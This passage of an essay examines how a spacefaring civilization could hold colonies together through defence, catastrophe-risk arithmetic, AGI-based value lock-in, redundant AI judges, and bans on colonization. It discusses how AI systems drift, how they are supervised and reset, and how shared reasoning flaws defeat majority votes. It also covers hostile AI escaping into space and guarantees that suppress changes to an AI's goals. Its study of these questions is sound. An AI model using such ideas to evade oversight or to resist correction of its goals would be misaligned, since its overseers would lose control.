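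Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each controlled by a civilization that has invented everything useful and can harness the energy of its whole galaxy. He considers three kinds of weapon.

The first is the laser. Beams from all over one galaxy could meet on a spot a few hundred kilometres across in the other. By his figures, they would deliver about 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The target would get no warning, because no light could arrive ahead of the beam. But the attackers' information about the target would be five million years old by the time the beam landed. They could predict where a star would be by then, but not where a habitat would be if it changed course at random.

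The second weapon is a projectile moving at close to the speed of light. It needs no explosives, and it can steer toward a moving target. But it is slower than light, so the defenders may see it coming. They can make it miss without destroying it, by blinding its sensors and pushing it slightly off course. The push takes far less energy than the launch did.

Invasion ships are the third and weakest option. They have to slow down on arrival, which takes a great deal of fuel and produces a glow that defenders could see for thousands of years. The defenders would have all their industry at hand, while the invaders' supplies would be millions of years away.

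Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage between galaxies but only a small one between neighbouring stars. The table shows why distance matters, assuming that the defenders detect a projectile at launch and that a habitat drifts from its predicted path at one kilometre per second.

| Distance between the two sides | Age of aiming information when a laser beam lands | Distance a habitat could have strayed | Warning of a projectile at 0.9*c* | Warning of a projectile at 0.99*c* |
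| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 630 million km | 13 months | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 63 billion km | 110 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 17 light-years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Even at ten light-years, a laser would rarely hit a habitat that kept changing course. A beam 600 kilometres wide would need more than four trillion shots to cover every place the habitat might be, which would take 140 years at a thousand shots a second. Projectiles are the greater danger at this range. Defenders who saw the launch would have only five weeks to find and deflect a cold, dark object, and those who missed it would have less.

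A civilization can improve its odds by spreading out. Millidge recommends moving people and industry away from stars and planets into billions of mobile habitats, with hidden reserves and enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack. Spreading out would slow the thinking of large minds, because their parts must be close together to communicate quickly. A singleton would also find billions of habitats on random courses much harder to govern than a few planets.

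These conclusions assume two equally advanced opponents. A young colony with one city on one planet would be an easy target, whatever the balance between mature civilizations. Millidge also leaves out espionage and propaganda and treats each side as united, though a colony that could not be conquered from outside might still fall to a faction within it.

Others disagree about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Ćirković thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage even between stars, unless the attackers had far better technology. Stone, who warned that interstellar travel would probably doom the long-term future, expects attackers to win eventually, though he admits that few people he has talked to agree. He argues that destroying things is easier than building them, and gives the example of a country that may take centuries to build but that nuclear weapons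 could destroy within an hour.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating conquest and destruction as the same thing. Defence dominance protects a colony from conquest, but not necessarily from destruction. Nuclear weapons have made the great powers very hard to conquer and very easy to destroy, and colonies could be in the same position. A colony would then have no reason to attack a neighbour for its territory, but might still attack out of fear.

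### If no colony can conquer another

Strong defence dominance would make the first division of space extremely important. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, includes the settlement of space as a candidate among near-future events that could shape civilization for as long as it lasts. If star systems are easy enough to hold, whoever gets one first can keep it indefinitely. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first.

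The method of allocation would therefore matter for a very long time. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep their lead. An auction would favour whoever was richest then. A carefully designed rule could do better, but any mistake in it might last just as long. MacAskill thinks the division could come soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress, because sending probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

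MacAskill's argument depends on defence remaining dominant. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders too, until new weapons overcame them. He suggests that the advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it once there was nothing left to invent, because attackers could no longer develop a weapon to overcome it.

In *War in space*, a commentary on Millidge's essay, Rob Wiblin argues that each galaxy would probably stay with whoever settled it first. Conquest would use more resources than it gained, so even a machine that cared only about making paperclips would do better to stay at home and make them. The main exception is an attacker who hates what another civilization does and is willing to give up resources to stop it. Wiblin thinks even this attacker could often get its way with fewer resources by negotiating or trading.

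A patchwork of this kind might be peaceful, but it would not be a singleton, because a colony that can hold out against its neighbours can also hold out against its capital. Suppose that all systems have equal resources, and conquering one takes 100 times the resources it can devote to defence. A singleton that committed all its resources to one campaign could subdue a revolt by about 1% of its colonies, but not a revolt by 2%. Its chances would be worse in practice, because most of its forces would have to come from far away.

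If defence is easier than attack, war between colonies is less likely, but fragmentation is more likely. Colonies with very different values could live beside one another for billions of years, unable to impose those values on anyone else. The original government would survive as one power among many, and if a colony tortured its inhabitants, it could only plead, bargain or broadcast its disapproval.

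### Dangers that borders cannot stop

Some catastrophes would spread far beyond the colony that caused them. Stone lists ten kinds of danger that might end a civilization of any size. For each, Stone guesses the chance that it is possible and the chance that it would destroy a galactic civilization if it happened. The table shows five of the ten dangers.

| Danger | What it would involve | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization |
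| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-replicating machines | Probes that copy themselves and attack any civilization they find | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligence | An AI with the resources of a star system or more that uses other dangers on the list | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | Empty space drops to a lower energy state, in a bubble that grows at the speed of light and destroys all matter it reaches | 50% | 100% |
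| Strange matter | A hypothetical form of matter that converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | Technology that alters the constants of nature over a large region | 10% | 100% |

Stone stresses that these numbers are guesses. He gave 10% to most of the speculative physics to reflect his uncertainty, and says a more conservative figure would be 1%. He also suspects that his list includes fewer than half of the real dangers.

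Colonies could cause such a catastrophe by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end enormous suffering elsewhere in the galaxy. Deterrence would not stop someone who expected to die in the attempt and thought the result worth it.

The first two dangers in the table depend on the balance between attack and defence. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Lukas Finnveden argues that an advanced civilization could watch for hostile replicators and destroy them before they became too powerful. Stone replies, in effect, that replicators could study any defence and redesign themselves to beat it. Both offer only general arguments.

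Vacuum decay is different because no known defence could work and no warning could arrive before the bubble did. But it may be impossible to cause. Finnveden points out that Stone's 50% comes from a survey about whether a lower energy state exists, and that respondents gave much lower odds that technology could trigger the decay. Ćirković considers it irresponsible to present the danger as established, since physicists still lack a complete theory of how matter behaves at the highest energies.

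Ćirković also mocks the idea of a weapon that destroys a galaxy. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would last tens of millions of years. This is a good argument against brute force, but it doesn't apply to replicators or vacuum decay, which would spread on their own once started.

### Many colonies and small chances

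If such a catastrophe is possible, a large civilization has many chances to cause it. Let *p* be the chance that any one colony sets it off, and *N* the number of colonies. If the colonies are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

With 100 billion colonies (*N* = 10¹¹), the results are as follows:

| Chance per colony (*p*) | Average number of colonies that set it off | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
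| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 100 | practically 100% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 | 1% |

If the risk is one in a billion per colony, the chance of escaping is about one in 10⁴³. To keep the total risk under 1%, each colony's risk has to stay below about one in ten trillion. If each colony faces that risk every century, it is still far too high for a civilization that hopes to last, because keeping the total under 1% for a billion years would require a risk of no more than 10⁻²⁰ per colony per century.

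In another comment beneath Stone's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this problem remains even if every colony is loyal and well coordinated, because even a singleton that never fragmented would increase its risk of accidents by adding colonies. Ord has long thought that a common constitution could forbid colonies to attack one another or to build advanced weapons, but it couldn't prevent accidents.

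More colonies also bring more safety, because they can replace one another. Ord illustrates the trade-off with a simple model. Each century, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle any planet that is lost. One planet faces a 10% risk of extinction per century, and two face about 1%. The risk is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63% per century. The numbers are arbitrary, but for a wide range of values the risk falls and then rises as planets are added.

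The calculation with 100 billion colonies, like the earlier one about secession, assumes that the colonies are independent. Suppose instead that they all run on one design, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a hidden flaw. With the flaw, each colony has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe, and without it the chance is zero. The average chance per colony is still one in a billion, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now only 0.1%, because a catastrophe can happen only if the shared design is flawed.

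Uncertainty about the laws of physics also limits the risk. If there is only a 10% chance that any technology could trigger vacuum decay, the total risk from it cannot exceed 10%, however many colonies there are. Catastrophe is therefore "practically certain" only if the danger is real and each colony has a separate chance of causing it.

Ord suggests that some colonies might not add to the risk, either because they have no inhabitants and simply collect energy, or because they have people but no technology capable of ending a galaxy. He also doubts that risk grows with population as it does with the number of independent governments, since a well-run star system need not be as dangerous as its most reckless citizen. But a few careless colonies could account for most of the total risk. If one colony in a million has a risk of 10⁻⁷ and all the others have a risk of 10⁻¹⁵, the total is about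 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the careless ones.

A shared design would reduce the number of separate ways to cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe, but it would make colonies worse backups for one another. If ten colonies each have an independent 10% chance of collapse, the chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion. If each still has a 10% chance but they collapse only because of one shared flaw, the chance that all ten collapse is one in ten.

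## Locking values before departure

Colonies built to one design may fail together, but they are also less likely to become rivals. A singleton could go further with value locking, which means giving every colony the same goals and keeping them fixed, or changeable only by approved routes, for a very long time. Bostrom suggests a simple version, in which the singleton sends out only colonists with a built-in desire to obey its basic laws.

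In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that locking in values could work. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursues almost any goal they choose for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible with enough effort, not that anyone will or should do it.

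### How an institution could keep its goals

An institution that means to follow its founders' wishes needs a detailed record of them. Writing is a poor way to keep one because readers can't ask about new situations. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead, such as a software copy of a founder's brain or an AI that had talked with the founders at length about how to handle unusual cases.

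Because these minds are digital, error correction can protect them from random damage. Copies in many places protect them from accidents that destroy a whole computer, such as a meteor strike.

But a perfect record does not ensure that the systems acting on it stay loyal. An AI running a colony has to learn new facts and habits, and that learning might sometimes change its goals. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, rather than kept in a separate list that learning leaves untouched. Finnveden told a reader that if an AI did keep its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, storing that one file safely would be enough to preserve them. The rest of the proposal is for AI whose goals are not separate in this way.

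Its main tool is resetting digital minds to an earlier saved state, which their operators can do as often as they like. An AI that runs a power station could go back to a well-tested state every night and lose whatever it had picked up during the day. Research and other jobs that need long experience don't allow this, so systems that have changed less would supervise those that have changed more and stop them from doing anything catastrophic.

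Unchanged copies would also decide hard cases. When a new dilemma arises, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, brief it and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The fresh copy's values could drift only during the briefing. To limit that risk, the institution could brief many copies in different ways, present the arguments in different orders, and let the copies compare their conclusions.

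Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs that a well-informed copy has drifted rather than just learned something. Its wishes may plainly contradict values that the founders stated clearly. A less informed copy, after hearing an honest summary of the well-informed copy's reasoning, may be confident that the well-informed copy has broken a rule the founders never wanted broken. Or the well-informed copy's verdict may depend on something irrelevant, such as which argument it heard first.

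Majority votes can correct for value drift that is effectively random. Many AIs with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question separately, and those that have kept their original values outvote the few that have drifted.

The briefing may be the weakest part of this scheme, because if a colony's officials have been drifting for 10,000 years, they will also be the ones who explain that period to the judge. In the stock-market experiments by Menon and colleagues, the models that took over from a drifted predecessor were fresh in the same sense, since they had only its record and their own instructions. Several continued in the wrong direction. In one version, the predecessor had to cut emissions for a while and then return to making profits, but it kept its old habits. Two of the newer models always got fully back to the right goal within ten rounds after a 16-round emissions phase,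 but only one did after a 32-round phase. Nobody had designed these models as judges, and better ones might recognize that a record is misleading.

### How many copies are enough

In a comment on the essay, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, at which a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting that long. If a computer stored three copies of each bit and reset them every day to match the majority, a petabyte would still pick up about a million errors. With five copies, the petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

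Accidents can also destroy an entire store. If each store has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being lost on any day, and its owners replace it within a day, five stores have a 99.96% chance of never all being lost at once. Keeping five copies of each bit in each of five stores takes 25 times the original storage. By the same formulas, seven copies in each of nine stores, or 63 times the storage, would keep the chance of an error in any of 100 billion colonies below 1%.

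Trammell wondered whether a civilization that devoted 96% of its storage to redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it needs this much protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. He also thought that the less careful rivals might be at a greater disadvantage, because random errors could leave a civilization "splintering into squabbling factions" that a united enemy could easily conquer.

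The same arithmetic applies to whole minds. Suppose each colony keeps several copies of its judge and checks and repairs them once a year, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted during the year. With five copies, the majority fails if three are corrupted in the same year. There are ten possible trios, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being corrupted together, so the annual chance of failure is about one in 100 million. The last column of the table covers 100 billion colonies for a billion years.

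| Copies of the judge | Chance that a majority fails in a given year | Expected failures in all colonies over a billion years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 trillion |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 13 million |
| 13 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 170 |
| 17 | 2.4 × 10⁻²³ | 0.002 |

With 17 copies, the chance of even one failure anywhere is about 0.2%. Each additional pair of copies makes a failure more than 250 times less likely, so a singleton could reach almost any level of safety against this kind of damage by adding copies.

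### Faults that all the copies share

The table is right only if the copies fail independently. Finnveden and colleagues think this is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger disturbances. If each colony had a one-in-a-million chance per year of installing a faulty update that corrupted all its judges at once, there would be about 100 trillion failures over the same period, whether each colony had 17 judges or 17,000.

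Partial overlap does much of the same damage. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula. If each of *N* voters is right with probability *p*, and the average correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, then the share of correct votes has variance

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*.

When *ρ* is zero, the variance approaches zero as the number of voters grows. If *ρ* is positive, the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*, and *N* voters reduce it only as much as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters would.

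Today's AI models make highly correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors in estimating quantities. Thirty estimates were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

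Better models may not help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had made them.

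These are errors about facts, not changes of values, and Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a protection against drift that is effectively random. But identical copies of one judge would presumably share more mistakes than models from rival companies do, so a vote among them guards well against errors caused by cosmic rays but poorly against a persuasive bad argument.

Wei Dai makes this objection in another comment on the essay. A civilization might, for example, be locked to the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a false but convincing proof that a new design produces twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The proof exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilization's AIs share, so every copy of the judge approves the change. The new design produces something other than pleasure, and the civilization stops doing what its founders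 wanted even though the stored goal is intact. Locking in one design for producing pleasure would not be safe either, because that design might be bad, or another false argument might mislead the AIs about how to produce more of it.

Finnveden broadly agreed. A civilization that keeps thinking about its values cannot be sure its reasoning is sound, but it can repeat that reasoning under different conditions and have many different minds review it. His best guess was that competent civilizations that try to get things right would mostly succeed.

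A flaw that every colony shares would not set the colonies against one another, just as drift in a common direction would not. A fault that affects all the judges in one colony and none elsewhere is more likely to create a rival. Neighbours can provide some protection against such a local fault, because a colony can compare its stored judge with theirs by radio, if it still cares about the result.

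### Taking the lock to other stars

Finnveden and colleagues briefly discuss how a civilization could keep its values locked as it spread through space. If it only wanted to outlive the Earth, it could settle a few neighbouring systems and stay in touch with them. Colonies spread across the galaxy or beyond would be too far apart for that, but they think the civilization could still keep its values locked. If every expedition leaves with stable values, each colony can keep the original values without hearing from the others. Colonies that meet later may have developed different methods of pursuing their goals, but they could settle the differences by a procedure they had all preserved from before departure.

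They don't say what the procedure would be. One possibility is to use the stored judges. Suppose two colonies both want to support as many good lives as possible, and their settlers meet at a red dwarf star. One colony has concluded that it is best to let the star burn slowly for trillions of years, and the other that it is best to take it apart and save its hydrogen. They combine all their evidence into one file, and each colony gives the file to its own copy of the founders' judge. The judges are identical programs with identical inputs, so they must reach the same ruling. Agreeing on the file might take centuries of messages, but the star would burn little of its hydrogen in that time. If the judges rate the plans equally, an arbitrary rule would do, such as giving the even-numbered stars in an old catalogue to the older colony.

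This works because neither colony gains by slanting the file. If each wanted the star for its own citizens, both would have a reason to exaggerate, and the loser would have a reason to ignore the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. Colonies could carry such a compromise from the start. It would have to override each colony's own interests, so its designers would still have to make part of each colony's goals impartial.

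Interpreting the goals is harder to arrange at a distance. Within an institution, supervisors could each learn what the goals mean and check other systems against that understanding, or they could check only that the other systems intend to do what a central interpreter wants. Finnveden and colleagues prefer the central interpreter for complicated goals. The institution can take great care over a single interpretation, a system in doubt can ask for clarification, and everyone can coordinate around one ruling even when the right answer is unclear. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if each part of the institution keeps its own version of the values, the versions may come to differ slightly and perhaps cause a conflict much worse than the original disagreement. The centre could consist of several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result, so that the institution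 doesn't depend on a single mind.

Communication delays between stars severely limit how far colonies can centralize the interpretation of their locked values. A colony 50 light-years from the central interpreter waits 100 years for an answer, so it needs its own interpreter for anything urgent. That creates the risk of divergent interpretations that the central interpreter was meant to remove.

A colony could treat its own rulings as provisional. It would act, report the case, and, once the central ruling arrived, follow it in similar cases. This might work for deciding how much of a planet to leave wild, but it wouldn't help with an irreversible decision that couldn't wait a century for an answer.

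### What storage cannot protect

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction gives no protection against conclusions that a program reaches by running correctly. They think shifts in the meaning of concepts are an especially difficult case, because most goals refer to other concepts and it is unclear what happens to a goal when the meaning of one of those concepts shifts.

Suppose the founders tell every colony to keep its population above a million people. In one colony, a million people gradually link their brains until they think as a single mind. In another, one woman makes a million copies of herself. Both colonies have preserved the instruction exactly, but each colony's judge might count either one person or a million. If each judge has learned only about its own colony, the two may extend the concept of a person in different ways, and each colony may then think the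 other has broken the rule. Colonies could reduce this risk by sending one another their hard cases, since a judge who has considered both cases is less likely to settle on a definition that suits only one.

Fixing a goal's meaning does not prevent a conflict of interest like the one between the two identical star-collectors. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a human brain could clash in the same way, and they expect designers to have more control over the goals of a newly built AI. A singleton that wants to use locking to prevent fragmentation would therefore do better to send newly built AIs than copies of its rulers.

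The lock also has to be in place before the first colonists leave. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution on Earth could start with enough stability for a few decades and add more as it learned how. A ship that left during those decades would carry an early, weaker version of the lock. The home government could send improvements by radio, but only a colony that was still loyal would install them. Suppose one colony in a million leaves without a lock, its descendants remain unlocked, and unlocked colonies found 10% more daughter colonies than locked ones do. While empty systems remain plentiful, unlocked colonies would become the majority after about 145 generations.

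Colonies would also build new minds, and each would have to pass its locked values on to its successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this problem for present-day governments, asking how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will not help it trample on others. An AI that refused to help might still assist in developing a successor that would not refuse, so each system would also have to refuse to work on any successor without the same guarantee. According to the paper, such a guarantee would likely be extremely hard to build. It would probably also mean suppressing people's ability to change an AI's goals, an ability often thought necessary for preventing accidents with powerful AI. A singleton could test its first locked minds at home indefinitely, but it would never see most of the successors built in the colonies.

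### How confident the essay is, and the option of standing still

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information can survive and that a dominant institution could defend itself against everyone but aliens. They are less certain that AI systems would keep pursuing the institution's goals. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think an institution could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

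Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that cities, firms and nations can live indefinitely and still change their values, and that software is immortal but "consistently rots". These examples suggest that immortality alone doesn't keep values stable. They are weaker evidence against resets and fresh judges, which no city has ever had. Software rot is still a useful comparison, because old programs usually stop working when everything around them changes, not because their bits decay, and a founders' judge could become useless in the same way.

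As a last resort, the institution can avoid encountering anything new. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if an argument keeps corrupting or dividing its AIs, the institution could choose a safe but second-best option and train simple systems to recognize and block that argument. It could also forbid philosophy, or even halt all technological and social change, so that it only faced cases the founders had already decided. Because of this fallback, they are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth.

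Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter that reliably blocked every argument exploiting a flaw in an AI's reasoning. Finnveden replied that an institution could do it by being "unreasonably conservative", confining most AIs to narrow jobs and letting a few work on engineering but none on anything resembling ethics, though he added that this seemed a bad idea. Dai later questioned whether an institution could stop philosophy without also stopping technology, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

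Halting change suits a spacefaring singleton less well than one that stays on Earth. A spacefaring singleton could not stop until it was able to build starships. After that, every new planet could present situations that the founders had not decided how to handle, and a colony that refused to adapt might fail. The policy is more practical for machines that do the same simple job everywhere, such as collecting energy, than for societies that have to live in each new place.

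### How long a lock would last

Even a very good lock may have some chance of ending each year. If this chance is a small constant *k*, the lock lasts about 1/*k* years on average, or about a million years if *k* is one in a million. An expansion at nearly the speed of light could fill the Milky Way in that time, but the lock would have an 8% chance of lasting the 2.5 million years needed to reach Andromeda.

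The average can mislead when there are many colonies. Suppose that each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of losing its lock. A single colony would stay locked for a trillion years on average. Among 100 billion independent colonies, the first would break away after about ten years, although half would still be locked after almost 700 billion. The founders' values would survive in most places for an extremely long time, but the singleton would have to deal with defectors almost from the beginning. (If a shared flaw were the only thing that could break the lock, all the colonies would lose it together, after a trillion years on average.)

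A lock-in could end without having failed. For example, an AI might have locked in some arrangement only as a means to a further goal, and drop it on finding a better means. The yearly chance of a lock-in ending would probably be high while the institution still had rivals at home, fall once it was secure, and rise again if it met aliens.

MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders secure their power for ten years, then use those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, with each period twice as long as the last. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, they have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and are certain to lose power eventually. But if the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing it.

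A distant colony would have trouble repeating this process, which depends on learning from each period how to survive the next. If the colony changes its safeguards as it learns, it is no longer running exactly what the founders tested.

### The price of permanence

A perfect lock would also preserve the founders' mistakes. If a slave-owning empire had locked its values in 1700 and then spread to the stars, its colonies might still be defending slavery a million years later.

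MacAskill thinks designing new minds could remove one source of moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones take up better ideas. If morality advances the same way, its progress depends on each generation growing up without too much pressure to agree with the last. People who can choose their successors' values may leave them no room to disagree. MacAskill adds that a dictator with this power wouldn't need to spy on anyone, because the population would sincerely support the regime. A singleton locked to terrible values could therefore look happy and united from a distance.

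These methods might be cruel. It would be seriously wrong to wipe a human's memory every night, or to start a thousand copies of someone to answer one question and then delete them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that treating AI systems this way might also be wrong. They think designers might be able to create minds that such treatment does not harm, but they leave the question open, partly because they also want to know what unscrupulous people could do. A singleton with 17 judges in each of 100 billion colonies would be resetting 1.7 trillion minds.

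In the same discussion, Dai wrote that if the only way to lock values wasted 99% of what the universe could have been worth, knowing that would be more important than knowing that locking was technically feasible.

A singleton could avoid some of these drawbacks by locking in only a procedure for changing the colonies' goals. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist every influence except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The colonies' goals could then change through a fair vote, but not through random damage, a coup or a manipulative argument.

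A civilization could lock in a voting procedure for revising its values instead of the values themselves. This looks like the obvious choice on one planet, but between stars it brings back part of the risk that colonies will drift apart. If each colony may revise its values by its own vote, colonies with different histories may choose different values, and the lock will then preserve those differences. If only all the colonies together may change the rules, they stay united but can rarely correct a mistake, since a vote across the Milky Way takes about 150,000 years. The colonies could keep joint control over a few rules about how they treat one another and leave everything else to local votes, but they would then need to agree on which matters were local.

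The choice would be much easier if careful reflection led everyone to the same conclusions, because colonies could then revise their values freely and still end up in agreement. Finnveden and colleagues do not rule this out. It might happen if there are moral facts that any careful thinker would discover. Only institutions that refused to think about some philosophical questions could then stay different forever. Nobody knows whether reflection works this way, and a singleton that sent out colonies on the assumption that it does would find out whether it was right only when it was too late to call them back.

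MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. He admits that this is paradoxical, because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a central power strong enough to protect the reflection might itself lock values in. He would rather leave more to competition, which he expects to make values converge much more slowly than a central regulator would.

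Postponing departure is another way to keep options open, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends considering restrictions on space settlement for this reason. Without them, an early rush for territory could fix the distribution of power before anyone had decided what was worth locking in. A delay would also let a singleton test its locked minds for centuries, but it would be useless if even one group with other plans left early.

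## Controlling colonies by bans, launch policy and local enforcers

A government that can postpone departures might instead forbid them, and in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a strong world government would be tempted to do so. People have enforced shared norms for at least a million years, first within foraging bands, then within farming societies, and today through laws that many countries share. Hanson expects this trend to produce much stronger global government over the coming centuries. That government might regulate economic competition, population growth and value drift, and artificial life would make regulating all three more urgent by speeding up natural selection.

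An independent colony could drop any of these regulations. Its population might grow very fast, its values might drift, and its industries might outcompete those at home. Independent colonies would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government. Banning settlement beyond some manageable distance may look simpler than tight control from home, which light-speed delay would make very hard.

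### Why a ban must never fail

A single escaped ship can defeat a ban on colonization, because it can found colonies that found more colonies, until the ban covers only one star system among billions. A police force, by contrast, still protects most homes if it catches most burglars. Hanson calls the ban's weakness the single failure problem, and expects it to get worse as colonies multiply, spread out and acquire better technology.

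The ban also has to last. If the chance of a lasting escape is one in a thousand per century, the ban will survive for 100,000 years on average, which is a short time for a galaxy. To have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, the government would have to keep the risk below one in a billion per century. A reader commenting on Hanson's essay asks what kind of tyranny could keep escapes at zero forever, when North Korea, with the world's strictest limits on emigration, still loses thousands of people a year by the reader's figure.

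Starships are easier to notice than people crossing a border, but a civilization that used most of the Sun's light could still overlook a launch, because it would take only a tiny share of the energy supply. Accelerating a 1,000-ton ship to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10²² joules. That is more than 20 years of humanity's present energy use, but the Sun gives off that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Smaller probes would be even easier to hide.

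A government that missed the launch could pursue the fugitives. A pursuer that left a year later at the same speed would reach the nearest star a year after them, when they would have had little time to build defences. This works only if the government knows where the fugitives are going, and if they scatter a thousand small probes, it has to catch every one.

### What a ban costs

A government that kept everyone in the solar system would give up all but one of the Milky Way's hundred billion or more stars. It would also be at a great disadvantage if it met an expanding alien civilization. But Hanson suspects that a danger perhaps a billion years away would matter little compared with more immediate concerns.

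A ban also leaves much unclaimed material for anyone who breaks it. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes this problem for AI systems that guard the Earth. The human institutions in charge of such a system may not want to colonize space, or may have no mandate to. A hostile AI that escaped into space could then use the material there, for instance to build an enormous laser. A reader of the essay replied that the Earth's defenders would have the advantage at first, because a cheap projectile could wreck a large, thin structure in space. The advantage might not last, since far more energy is available in space than on Earth. Similarly, a home government that used the energy of only one star might face fugitives who used the energy of ten.

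### Bringing resources home

A less drastic policy would be to send machines to mine other star systems and ship the resources back, without founding colonies. The government would keep direct control over how people used the resources, instead of relying on distant colonists to use them as it wished.

Transport would waste much of what the machines collected. Hydrogen releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy when it fuses into helium. Accelerating a cargo of hydrogen to a tenth of the speed of light takes energy equal to 0.5% of its mass, or most of what the cargo would yield as fuel. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the energy needed falls to less than 1% of the yield, but the trip takes 425 years from the nearest star and a million years from a star 10,000 light-years away. The distant star could supply the energy for transport, but a colony there could have used that energy itself.

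Machines sent to exploit many stars would have to copy themselves. A machine that can mine, manufacture and reproduce at another star has nearly everything it needs to found a colony, so the government would have to trust it not to. If engineers could build machines that stayed loyal for a million years, the government might have less reason to avoid colonies. Still, a mining robot does not have to learn much or cope with a changing society, so it should be easier to keep loyal than a colony's rulers.

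### Launching every probe from home

Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* suggests how a singleton could expand without long chains of colonies founding colonies. They argue that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, at up to 99% of the speed of light. They estimate that launching all the probes would take six hours in a representative case and 11,000 years in the most pessimistic one. On arrival, each probe would send copies of itself to every star in its galaxy.

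Even the farthest colony would then be only two steps from home, one to its galaxy and one to its star. If each step has a 99.9% chance of preserving the founders' purpose, 99.8% of colonies would still have it after two steps, whereas less than 2% would after the 4,000 steps of Bainbridge's slow crossing of the galaxy. Selection would also have little effect, because a type of colony that founds 10% more daughter colonies than its rivals gains only 21% on them in two generations. And since the first wave would claim every system, colonies that later became keen to expand would find no empty ones. Colonies could still drift from the founders' purpose after they arrived, and come into conflict with their neighbors.

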